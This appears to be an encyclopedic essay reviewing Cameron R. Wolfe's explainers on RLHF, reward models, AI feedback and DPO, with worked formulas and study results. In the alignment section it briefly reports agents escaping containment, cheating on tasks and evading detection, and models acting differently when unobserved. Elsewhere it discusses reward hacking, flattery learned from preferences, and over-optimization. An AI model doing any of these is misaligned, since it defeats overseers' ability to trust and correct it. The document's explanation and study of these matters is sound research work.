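# Cameron R. Wolfe's explainers on RLHF and preference tuning

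## Cameron R. Wolfe, the newsletter and what "alignment" means in it

Large language models first learn by predicting text, but a model with only that training makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further, often on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Cameron R. Wolfe, a machine-learning researcher, has explained this further training since 2023 in *Deep (Learning) Focus*, a Substack newsletter. His long, technical explainers cover reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first well-known chat models, and several later methods that simplify or replace it.

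Wolfe's professional site, *Leveraging AI to solve practical problems at scale*, lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from the University of Texas at Austin and a doctorate from Rice University (2020–2023) under Anastasios Kyrillidis. It gives Wolfe's research interests as optimization, continual learning and training algorithms with theoretical backing. Wolfe worked in industry while studying, first at Salesforce and then at Alegion, became Director of AI at the e-commerce company Rebuy in 2023, and moved to Netflix in 2024. The alumni entry from OptimaLab, Kyrillidis's group at Rice, gives the same dates for the doctorate, describes its topic as "theories and perspectives on practical deep learning", and lists Wolfe as having gone to Rebuy and now being at Netflix.

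The author notes at the end of the explainers show the same career path. Wolfe signs *The Story of RLHF* as Director of AI at Rebuy; the piece cites papers from October 2023, so it dates from late 2023 or 2024. Wolfe signs *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, published in July 2025, as Senior Research Scientist at Netflix, and a later overview of reinforcement learning as Staff Research Scientist. According to Wolfe's professional site, the Netflix job involves helping creative writers produce promotional material with AI. None of these employers built the models that figure most in the explainers, such as OpenAI's InstructGPT or Meta's LLaMA-2. Wolfe writes about those models from a close reading of other people's papers, so the explainers are worth checking against the papers.

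Wolfe was also learning the subject. Wolfe began the first series on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) in September 2023, and admitted in *Basics of Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* to being one of the practitioners who avoid the technique out of "a simple lack of understanding". Wolfe planned to start with basic definitions and work up to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that early RLHF relied on.

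### How an explainer is built

Wolfe assumes little prior knowledge and starts with prerequisites. *The Story of RLHF* first explains supervised learning, then alignment, then ROUGE, an older metric that scores a summary by counting the words it shares with a human-written one. It then describes RLHF itself and covers the methods and experimental results of two founding papers, each under its own heading, followed by shorter notes on newer variants. Wolfe includes block quotations from the papers and cites numbered references for most claims.

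The later pieces contain more mathematics and code. For DPO, Wolfe derives the training loss in four steps, proves that it leads to the same best policy as RLHF, and then shows how to run the method with a few lines of Python. *REINFORCE* spends a large part of its length on general reinforcement learning before introducing the algorithm, and Wolfe acknowledges taking much of that background from an earlier post. He reuses whole passages from one explainer to the next, so readers can follow each piece on its own. The reuse also makes revisions easy to spot when a passage reappears a year later with different advice.

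Wolfe published the preference-training pieces in two groups. The first includes a post on supervised finetuning from September 11, 2023, two weeks before the reinforcement-learning series began, as well as a piece on policy gradients, the mathematics under PPO, and *The Story of RLHF*. The second group, by the dates in Wolfe's archive, began with DPO on July 28, 2025. A comparison of online and offline training followed on September 8, REINFORCE on September 29, PPO on October 27 and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that became popular for training reasoning models, on November 24. In January and February 2026, Wolfe added posts on practical fixes to GRPO, continual learning and rewards computed from written checklists. The later overview combines most of this material.

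Besides preference training, Wolfe's newsletter covers transformer architecture, mixture-of-experts models, reasoning models and agents. The June 2025 introduction to agents drew 362 likes, compared with 128 for the DPO explainer.

The newsletter's subscription page listed over 51,000 subscribers in May 2026. Wolfe's stated aim there is to "contextualize and explain important topics in AI research", and the page includes three endorsements, all from people who write their own machine learning newsletters. Sebastian Raschka, the best known of them, calls the newsletter a favorite for technical deep-learning content. Wolfe chose these endorsements to attract subscribers. They show that some peers are willing to recommend the newsletter, but neither they nor the subscriber count measures its accuracy.

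### The stages of training

In the DPO explainer, Wolfe divides the training of a language model into roughly four stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in internet-scale text. Supervised finetuning (SFT) keeps the same prediction task but uses a much smaller set of high-quality responses for the model to imitate, which teaches it basic formatting and to follow instructions.

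In the next stage, preference training, people or another model in their place compare responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. In RLHF, developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score, and then train the language model to write responses that score well. In the fourth stage, the score comes from a rule instead. For example, a program compares the answer to a math problem with the known solution, or runs generated code against tests. Wolfe calls this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards and finds it most useful for reasoning.

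This list revises the one in *The Story of RLHF*, where Wolfe had pretraining, SFT and RLHF, followed by "(maybe) some additional finetuning" to suit the application. Verifiable rewards were not a separate stage. By 2025 they were a standard one, and Wolfe added that the order and setup of the stages after pretraining vary from model to model.

Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, judge that post-training recipes changed more in the past year than in the three before it. They describe a single pipeline of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning in 2022–2023, open recipes that ran SFT, DPO and verifiable rewards in sequence in 2024, and recipes centered on large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2025. In their 2026 example, developers train many specialist models and merge them into one. Wolfe's four stages are still useful as vocabulary,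 but they are a dated description of how a leading laboratory arranges its training.

### Reward minus a penalty for drift

One formula runs through nearly all of these explainers. During reinforcement learning the developer adjusts the policy, which is the field's name for the language model in training, so as to

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy π's response to it, and r(x, y) is the reward, or score, for that response. E stands for the average over many prompts and responses. The first term alone would push the policy toward whatever scores highest. The second term pulls it back toward the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy usually taken at the end of SFT. Wolfe notes that when developers run several rounds of RLHF, the reference for one round may be the model produced by the previous round. The larger the number β, the more strongly the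 second term keeps the policy close to the reference model.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = E[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ]

with the average taken over responses that the current policy writes. To estimate it, a developer has the policy write a response, asks how probable each token was under the policy and under the reference model, adds up the logarithms for each model and subtracts one total from the other. Suppose the policy has come to find each token of a 20-token response twice as likely as the reference model does. Each token contributes log 2, about 0.69, and the whole response about 13.9. With β at 0.1, a common value, the penalty takes roughly 1.4 off the reward. A single response can give a negative figure, when the policy happens to write something the reference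 model would have found more likely. The true average never falls below zero.

The order of the two models matters because the divergence from π to π_ref generally differs from the divergence from π_ref to π. Wolfe makes this point, but a footnote in the DPO explainer reverses the order. It describes the divergence as the information lost when the given distribution approximates the reference, while the divergence in the formula is the information lost when the reference model approximates the policy.

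Wolfe's advice on estimating the divergence has since improved. In the DPO explainer, Wolfe lists four alternative lines of code, including the plain difference of log probabilities and its absolute value, without explaining how they differ. The absolute value is a poor choice because its average exceeds the divergence whenever the two models disagree. In the later overview, Wolfe keeps the plain difference, now called k1, and adds a second estimator, k3, which equals e^d − d − 1, where d is the reference model's log probability minus the policy's. Both equal the true divergence on average. Wolfe finds k3 attractive for training because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

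In *The Story of RLHF*, Wolfe gives two reasons for the KL penalty, both in connection with a 2020 paper on summarization by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few kinds of output, and it keeps the summaries from straying too far from those seen in training. The second reason matters especially in RLHF, because a reward model learns from a limited set of examples and its scores become less trustworthy on text unlike them. In a footnote to the later overview, Wolfe reports that developers of reasoning models now use KL penalties less often. This may be partly because a rule that checks whether a sum is correct doesn't have the reward model's weakness. Wolfe's explanation is that the policy may need to change a great deal in very large training runs, and a penalty for moving away from the starting point can hold it back.

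### Alignment as a property of outputs

In *The Story of RLHF*, Wolfe defines alignment as teaching a model "to produce output that aligns with human desires". Alignment typically begins with a list of criteria. Wolfe's examples are helpfulness, safety and factuality, which are close to the "helpful, honest, harmless" of the InstructGPT paper. SFT and RLHF then train the model to meet these criteria, and human ratings or fixed tests measure how well it does.

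The definition is practical because a team that adopts it knows what to write in its instructions to annotators and what to measure afterwards. It is less clear about whose desires count. Wolfe refers to "human users", but hired annotators usually make the comparisons. Wolfe recommends that researchers stay in close contact with the annotators to maximize how often the two groups agree, so that the data reflect the team's chosen criteria. The model then learns the developer's idea of what users want, which may be close to what they actually want, though the definition does not ensure this.

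Wolfe's use of "alignment" has also narrowed. The earlier piece sets out the criteria first and treats both SFT and RLHF as ways to align a model. In the DPO explainer, Wolfe assigns alignment to the preference stage and describes that stage's purpose as teaching the model to generate outputs that people rate positively. People can rate a false answer highly, for example when a confident error reads well, so dropping factuality as a separate criterion removes a check on such errors. Wolfe does not mention the change, which may only be shorthand in a piece about one algorithm.

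Other writers on AI use "alignment" more broadly, to cover what goals a model has, if any, and how it behaves when nobody is checking. Brown (2026), in *Weekly Intel*, summarizes a post by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on AI agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated toward goals nobody had specified. Bengio places this behavior in the longer history of what researchers call misalignment. Wolfe's definition does not easily cover such cases. Two models could give identical responses to every prompt in training and testing, even if one of them would act differently when it could tell that no one was watching. Both would meet the stated criteria equally well. The formula above cannot distinguish them either, since r(x, y) scores only the responses that the policy produces during training. Still, responses are what a trainer can score,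 and a method that makes them more helpful and accurate is useful even if it does not settle what the model would do elsewhere.

In *The Story of RLHF*, Wolfe mostly uses "misalignment" for the mismatch between the training objective of predicting human-written text and the goal of producing good text, and for the mismatch between ROUGE scores and quality. The exception is a passage quoted from the summarization paper, in which Stiennon and colleagues give longer-term worries about misaligned AI as part of their motive. They write that a summarizer that invents facts does little harm and is easy to catch, but that the mistakes of more powerful systems "will likely become more subtle and safety-critical". Wolfe admires their foresight, noting that they wrote more than two years before ChatGPT, then moves on to InstructGPT and does not ask whether RLHF would catch those subtler mistakes.

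Wolfe doesn't raise that question in the DPO explainer either. The omission isn't evidence of an opinion, since both pieces are meant to teach a training method, and a writer can do that while holding almost any view about the risks of advanced AI. Wolfe comes closest to the wider question when writing about reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In the later overview, Wolfe treats it as a weakness of learned reward models and calls the risk "much lower" when a deterministic check supplies the reward. The design advice in that overview's section on training agents covers tool interfaces, credit for intermediate steps, stale data and running thousands of environments at once.

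## Why Wolfe prefers human comparisons to written examples

Annotators can show a model which outputs are good by writing responses for it to imitate, as in SFT, or by comparing responses it has already written, as in RLHF. In *The Story of RLHF*, Wolfe advises doing both in sequence but argues that the comparisons achieve more.

Wolfe's argument starts from a mismatch between SFT's objective, which is to predict human-written text, and the developer's goal, which is good text. Wolfe takes this point from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which explains that the SFT objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and that it pushes the model to reproduce a dataset's weak examples along with its strong ones.

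Wolfe argues that ranking several responses takes less effort than writing one from scratch, so a team can gather more judgments, and he expects them to be more accurate. Annotators can also usually tell which of two responses is better, even if they couldn't write either. Wolfe therefore concludes that RLHF can train a model to write better than its annotators, while SFT limits the model to the quality of the examples they write.

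For this to work, the candidates have to include responses better than the annotators' own. Wolfe says that a language model generates all of them, but in the summarization study annotators also judged summaries written by people, which Wolfe lists among the sources in a footnote. The argument requires only that some candidates come from the model.

### Two early experiments

Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, and had 123,169 posts after filtering. They first trained models to imitate these summaries, then ran RLHF on comparisons that hired annotators made between pairs of summaries. The comparison dataset they released has 64,832 entries.

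People compared each model's summary with the one the Reddit author had written. They preferred the summary from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. A 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model did better than the 1.3-billion one. The RLHF models had learned to write longer summaries, which accounted for part of their advantage. With length controlled, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate fell by about five points, to roughly 65%.

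The experiment supports Wolfe's case less directly than these figures suggest. The supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had quickly written for their own posts. The RLHF models started with the same training, then also learned from thousands of hours of judgments by trained, closely supervised annotators. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality written examples, and they left a comparison with such examples to future work. Wolfe doesn't mention this missing comparison, although it bears on whether comparing summaries is a better use of an annotator's time than writing them.

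The claim about surpassing annotators also goes beyond this evidence, because the model beat Reddit users and the annotators never wrote competing summaries. A human-written reference can be easy to beat, too. On a dataset of news articles, the annotators preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary.

Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the method from summaries to general instructions in 2022, producing InstructGPT. By Wolfe's account, they used 40 screened annotators. They used over 13,000 prompts with responses for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, which is efficient because ranking nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

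People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. But GPT-3 had only been pretrained, while InstructGPT had also gone through SFT and RLHF, so these results reflect the combined effect of both stages and don't isolate the effect of the human comparisons used in RLHF.

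Both experiments are now history, and leading developers have moved on from the pipeline they helped establish.

Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, is a closer test because Meta followed the same models through SFT and then RLHF. As Wolfe recounts in *The History of Open-Source LLMs*, Meta found that written examples beyond about 27,000 brought diminishing benefits, and that the SFT model's responses were often as good as those the annotators wrote. Meta therefore moved its annotators toward comparisons, collected more than a million, and ran five rounds of RLHF, with a newly trained reward model for each new batch. Wolfe reads Meta's results as showing that helpfulness and safety improved drastically with each round. The annotators' writing had become the bottleneck, as Wolfe's argument predicts, but Meta did not test how much the models would have improved if it had spent the same money on better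 examples.

### How comparisons become a score

A reward model is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a score instead of a next token. Annotators supply only choices, never scores, so the developer needs a rule that connects the two. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* names the most common version the Bradley–Terry reward model, after a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that people prefer response A to response B at

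P( A preferred to B ) = 1 / ( 1 + e^−(r_A − r_B) )

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Training then minimizes

loss = −log P( the response the annotator chose is preferred )

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a score of 2 and the rejected one a score of 1. The difference is 1, which gives a probability of 73% and a loss of 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 27% and the loss 1.31, so training would change the model much more.

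Only the difference between two scores matters. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, so a score has no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues set one by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. In a footnote on this step, Wolfe says the average is taken over the whole training dataset. Under the paper's convention, a positive score means that the reward model rates the summary above the average human reference.

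Llama 2's annotators also recorded how much better the chosen response was. Meta used this by subtracting a margin m from the difference in scores:

loss = −log( 1 / ( 1 + e^−(r_A − r_B − m) ) )

For example, subtracting a margin of 1 from the gap between scores of 2 and 1 leaves 0, so the probability term drops to 50% and the loss rises to 0.69. The reward model must widen the gap to 2 to bring the loss back to 0.31. Wolfe explains that the margin makes the model separate responses further when their quality differs greatly.

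Wolfe calls reward models "surprisingly accurate" at capturing quality. On news articles, which its training had not included, the summarization paper's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with annotators 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as annotators agreed with one another (66.9%). It also beat the older ROUGE metric, whose agreement with annotators fell from about 57% on summaries from the supervised models to about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from the RLHF model.

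The same reward model had learned to favor longer summaries, so it was worse than people at recognizing improvements that shortened them. When annotators edited summaries to improve them and made them shorter, other people judged the edited version better 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

Reducing preferences to a single number creates a more basic problem. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. *Lecture 8*, from the same site as the textbook, warns that preferences on complex questions can form such loops, and that they drift during and after labeling and depend on the question's framing. The Bradley–Terry formula can treat some of this as noise, but it still assumes a stable underlying order.

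### What curated examples and imitation can do

In *Supervised Fine-Tuning (SFT) with Large Language Models*, Wolfe (2024) also recommends SFT as simple, cheap and useful for alignment, putting the cost of finetuning at several hundred dollars or less, compared with several hundred thousand for pretraining. The most striking evidence in its favor is LIMA, a 2023 version of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA finetuned on just 1,000 examples, without RLHF.

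According to Wolfe's *Data is the Foundation of Language Models*, 750 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples came from community question-and-answer sites and were filtered for quality. The researchers wrote or adapted the other 250 themselves, aiming for varied prompts and a uniform style of response. LIMA explains its result with the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment teaches it which format to use with users.

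LIMA's developers mainly measured what people thought of its responses. Wolfe reports that of 50 responses the developers checked by hand, half were excellent and six failed. On prompts unlike the training examples, 20% failed. According to the blog post *less is more lima*, people rated LIMA equal to or better than GPT-4 in 43% of paired comparisons, and equal to or better than DaVinci003, a version of GPT-3.5 with RLHF, in 65%.

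The DaVinci003 result is limited evidence against Wolfe's case. LIMA, trained on 1,000 examples, did about as well as DaVinci003, which was trained on human comparisons. But the two started from different pretrained models, so the result could reflect that difference as well as any effect of RLHF. Running RLHF on LIMA and comparing the model before and after would be a fairer test.

*The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a forum post, also criticizes the hypothesis, objecting that LIMA's developers published unusually few results and no benchmark tests. It argues that the published results count against the claim that a small set of examples is enough.

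Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't contradict the case for comparisons, since they may be a good way to select among things a pretrained model can already write. But it would limit how far RLHF can take a model past its annotators. The model may write better than they do, but it would do so with knowledge from pretraining. Wolfe quotes OpenAI's similar observation that RLHF did not improve GPT-4's exam results.

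Wolfe's emphasis shifted as Llama 2 appeared. In the LIMA piece, written when Falcon-40B was still the leading open model, Wolfe concludes that alignment by SFT needs little data if the data are good. *RLAIF*, which discusses Llama 2, says instead that recent research shows high-quality alignment needs both SFT and RLHF. The Llama 2 results support the view that RLHF adds something, but they don't establish that every good model needs it.

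Imitation models are a less favorable example of SFT. Developers train them on responses from a stronger model, such as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, tests this approach on models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, using 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data. The researchers evaluated the models with crowd raters and standard benchmarks, and the quality of the output surprised them at first.

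In Wolfe's summary, adding imitation data did not raise human ratings, and benchmark scores often fell below those of the original model. The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's style without its knowledge, and raters mistook fluent but false answers for good ones. The published version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, credits imitation with teaching models to follow instructions and avoid toxic outputs. But it concludes that more imitation data alone cannot close the gap in capabilities, and that better pretrained models help much more.

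Richer written examples can also help. Wolfe's counterexample is Orca, which was trained on five million ChatGPT responses and one million GPT-4 responses, with step-by-step explanations. It did far better than earlier imitation models but remained behind GPT-4.

These findings support Wolfe's complaint that SFT rewards resemblance. They also weaken the premise that people can recognize a better answer. If raters reward a confident style over accuracy when they evaluate a model, annotators may do the same when they compare answers for RLHF, and the reward model will learn the mistake. Wolfe warns that the human ratings of LIMA could have this problem, but *The Story of RLHF* does not extend the warning to preference data.

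### Costs, conflicts and over-optimization

Wolfe says RLHF needs a lot of expensive human data, handles conflicting criteria badly, can be unstable, and is more complicated than SFT. In the summarization study, reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, in addition to the annotators' time. For Llama 2, Wolfe cites more than a million comparisons and 100,000 SFT examples, a ratio of ten to one. Elsewhere, Wolfe gives the number of curated examples as 27,540, which makes the ratio about 36 to one.

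Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in Anthropic's early work on an assistant meant to be both, because a model that obeys every request will obey harmful ones. A reward model trained only on helpfulness often judged harmlessness poorly, and vice versa. Larger reward models were better at judging both. Meta used a separate reward model for each criterion when training Llama 2. Reward models can also be unstable to train. OpenAI kept InstructGPT's at six billion parameters because training the 175-billion version was sometimes unstable. DPO, covered in the next section, doesn't need a separate reward model.

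Wolfe's list omits over-optimization, though Stiennon and colleagues demonstrated it in the paper Wolfe was explaining. They trained a series of policies against an early reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some were optimized for its score much more strongly than others. Annotators compared each policy's summaries with the human references. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, the reward model kept predicting better results while annotators preferred the summaries less often, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with their preferences. In a related test, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level when summaries were chosen by ROUGE score, so the learned score was the better target, within limits.

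In *The Story of RLHF*, Wolfe recommends using reward models to evaluate a policy's outputs as well as to train it. If the same reward model does both, over-optimization won't show, because the score keeps rising while the summaries get worse. Stiennon and colleagues found the decline because they had people judge the summaries again.

Malik and colleagues (2026), in *RewardBench 2*, built a benchmark for reward models from new human-written prompts. They found that scores on it correlate highly with how well the models perform in use, both when developers use them to pick the best of several responses and when they use them to train a policy with PPO. The benchmark can therefore help a developer choose a reward model, but how strongly to optimize against that model is a separate question.

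A reward model that predicts its annotators perfectly can still lead to flattery. If people tend to choose responses that agree with them or praise their questions, those responses earn higher scores, and reinforcement learning produces more of them. A stronger KL penalty or a larger dataset of the same kind would not correct that preference. Telling annotators to value factuality helps only when they can spot the errors, and the raters of imitation models often could not. Stiennon and colleagues foresaw that someone could deliberately use human feedback to make a model more manipulative or to make people dependent on it.

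### Letting a model make the comparisons

Wolfe's solution to the cost of human data is to have another language model make the comparisons. In *RLAIF*, short for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, Wolfe starts with Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022. Anthropic's researchers wrote 16 principles and began with a model trained only to be helpful. They gave it about 182,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, then had it criticize each answer using a randomly chosen principle and revise it. After four revisions, they used the results for SFT.

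The finetuned model then wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and a separate language model judged which better fitted a principle. The judge's probabilities for the two responses served as the label, so the labels recorded how close each choice was. The researchers combined about 182,000 of these labels with about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, then trained as in ordinary RLHF. Wolfe likes the method partly because anyone can read the principles, whereas the standards behind thousands of individual human choices are hard to recover.

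A later Google study replaced all human labels in the comparison step with AI labels. Wolfe describes its early version, which focused on summarization. People preferred summaries from the AI-feedback and human-feedback models about equally often, and preferred both to human-written reference summaries about 80% of the time. The published version, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, also found comparable performance on helpful and harmless dialogue. It reports that AI feedback can improve on SFT even when the labeling model is no larger than the policy.

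Human comparisons are still valuable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that academic studies find synthetic preference data comparable to human data, yet leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. AI labels also depend partly on earlier human ones. Wolfe (2024) observes in *Using LLMs for Evaluation* that models judge human preferences well partly because developers have already trained them on human preference data.

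That explainer covers the use of models to judge other models' outputs. In the main study Wolfe discusses, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences 80% of the time, as often as people agreed with one another. In an earlier experiment, however, GPT-4 chose its own answers over GPT-3's in about 88% of cases, while people chose GPT-4's in about 48%. Some of that difference may be because people could declare a tie and GPT-4 could not.

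A judge can be useful in training without writing out an opinion. In Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment*, Nathan Lambert says the fine gradations of a single numerical score are a large advantage for reinforcement learning, though he expects reward models that generate text to become just as good or better.

Wolfe lists three main biases in model judges: they may favor a response because of its position in the prompt, because it is longer, or because they wrote it. They also struggle to grade answers to questions they cannot answer themselves, and a wrong answer in the prompt can mislead them. Wolfe suggests swapping the order of the responses and averaging the scores, showing the judge examples of sensible scoring, supplying correct answers to hard problems, and using several different models as judges.

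These remedies work better against some biases than others. Averaging over both orders offsets a preference for whichever response comes first, but not a preference for longer responses, because changing the order doesn't change their length. Using several judges can balance out their different preferences, but not a preference for length if they all share it. When such judges supply training labels, the reward model learns to favor longer responses, and the policy learns to write them.

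## Direct Preference Optimization and the gap between offline and online training

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues proposed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which doesn't need RLHF's separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the policy directly on the preference comparisons, using ordinary gradient descent to minimize a loss. In the July 2025 explainer, Wolfe recommends DPO mainly because it is simple and needs few computing resources. RLHF with PPO keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value function, which predicts future reward. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model.

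Wolfe also argues that DPO reaches the same best policy as RLHF. The mathematics is sound, but it describes an idealized problem. In most experiments, policies trained on a fixed dataset perform worse than those trained on their own new responses.

### From reward to loss

Wolfe's derivation starts from the objective that RLHF and DPO share, the average reward minus the KL penalty. If a developer could choose any policy at all, the best one would be

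π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

To show this, Wolfe divides the objective by −β and rearranges it until the only part that depends on the policy is its divergence from π*. A divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so π* is the solution. The best policy is the reference model with its probabilities shifted toward high-reward responses. If β is 0.1 and one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e, about 2.7. The partition function, Z(x), makes the probabilities add up to one.

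Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. Wolfe's second step turns the formula around to express the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt. In the third step, Wolfe puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two scores. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the two Z terms cancel. The fourth step replaces the unknown π* with π, the policy in training, and adjusts π to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible:

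loss = −log σ( β·Δ_chosen − β·Δ_rejected )

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), and Δ is the response's log probability under the policy minus its log probability under the reference model.

This is the loss for training a reward model, with β·Δ in place of the score. Wolfe uses the resemblance to show that DPO still involves reward modeling and removes only the separate reward model, contrary to a common misreading. The policy's probabilities, measured against the reference model's, provide what Wolfe calls an implicit reward, which a developer could use to rank any two responses to a prompt.

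### When the chosen response becomes less likely

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so both values of Δ are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the chosen response's log probability by 2 and lowers the rejected one's by 3, the margin between the implicit rewards becomes 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.47. The policy would then be about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen response.

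Suppose instead that the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 1 and that of the rejected one falls by 6. The margin is 0.1 × (−1 + 6), so it is again 0.5 and the loss is still 0.47. But the policy now writes the chosen response only 37% as often as the reference model did. A wider gap between the two changes lowers the loss, which depends only on that gap and not on whether the chosen response becomes more likely.

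Wolfe's account of the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model's parameters, leaves out this possibility. The gradient has one term that raises the chosen response's likelihood and another that lowers the rejected one's. A weight multiplies both terms and grows when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. Wolfe notes that this weight is essential because without it the model can degenerate into broken text. He concludes that together these parts "increase the likelihood of chosen completions" and reduce that of rejected ones. This is true of each term alone, but a single update applies both to the same parameters. When the two responses are similar, lowering the rejected one's likelihood tends to lower the chosen one's too.

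Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement and produced it by training three small models with DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. The preferred answer's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Other cases were harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", most of the probability moved from "Yes" to variants such as "yes".

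The effect also appeared in a more realistic test, in which Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% because the training moved probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. They traced displacement to pairs in which the model's internal representations of the two responses are very similar. Removing those pairs prevented the drop more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss.

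*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both likelihoods fall on test data as well as on the training examples. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives that a DPO step raises a response's likelihood if the response's true win rate in its comparisons is higher than the current policy implies, and lowers it if the true win rate is lower.

Wolfe's explainer cites a paper with evidence of this, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). Tang, Guo and colleagues found that the winning responses in their dataset became less likely in every experiment, most sharply in offline training. They add that offline training can still improve the policy. The improvement is therefore less direct than Wolfe's description of the gradient suggests.

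### What "guaranteed to be optimal" assumes

After the derivation, Wolfe gives a proof that the implicit reward is as general as any other. Two reward functions are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and every reward is equivalent to the implicit reward of some policy. Wolfe concludes that a model trained to match the preferences of the optimal policy is "guaranteed to be optimal".

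The proof shows that a suitable policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on conditions that Wolfe does not list. People's choices must follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The dataset must cover the responses the policy might generate, the model must be able to represent the best policy, and training must reach the exact minimum of the loss, with enough comparisons to remove sampling error.

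Coverage is the hardest of these to meet. A response that appears in no comparison has no direct effect on the loss. In the second example above, both responses lost probability, so other responses must have gained it. The loss would be 0.47 whether those other responses were excellent or terrible. In RLHF, the policy would eventually generate some of them during training, and the reward model would score them. This is partly why offline methods need broader data. *The Importance of Online Data* analyzes both families of methods in terms of coverage. It argues, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) summarize it in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, that an offline method cannot reliably keep the policy close to the reference model without stronger coverage.

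Wolfe addresses part of the problem. Practitioners often download a preference dataset whose responses came from other models, and Wolfe repeats the original paper's advice to run SFT on the chosen responses first, so that the reference model starts closer to the data. But the policy keeps changing during DPO while the dataset stays the same.

Tang and colleagues found a case in which the theory clearly failed. The theory implies that offline training on a strong policy's responses should produce a policy somewhat better than the one that generated them. But when they trained on responses from their best online policies, the new policy was only slightly better than the SFT model it started from. They suspect the theory failed because it assumes that every possible response has some chance of appearing in the data.

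Even a policy that met every condition would be optimal only for the reward that the annotators' choices imply, biases included.

Wolfe ends the explainer more cautiously than the proof would suggest, citing Tang and colleagues and one other comparison for the finding that "a performance gap can exist" between offline methods such as DPO and online reinforcement learning. Wolfe doesn't say how this finding fits with the proof's guarantee. The two are compatible only if the guarantee applies to the idealized problem, which a reader who stops at the proof would not learn.

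### Measuring the gap

Wolfe uses "online" and "offline" in two senses. *The Story of RLHF* calls RLHF offline because developers collect human preferences in batches. The DPO explainer calls the reinforcement-learning step of RLHF online because the policy writes new responses during training. Both descriptions can fit the same training run, since the human judgments can be fixed while the responses are new. The studies below use the DPO explainer's sense.

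Tang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared offline and online training on four public preference datasets covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. They first trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model as a stand-in for human judgment and used it to relabel all the comparisons. The offline policies, with 770 million parameters, learned directly from these labels. For the online policies, a second preference model of the same size learned from the labels and then judged the policy's new responses. The final win rates were also based on the 11-billion-parameter model's judgments.

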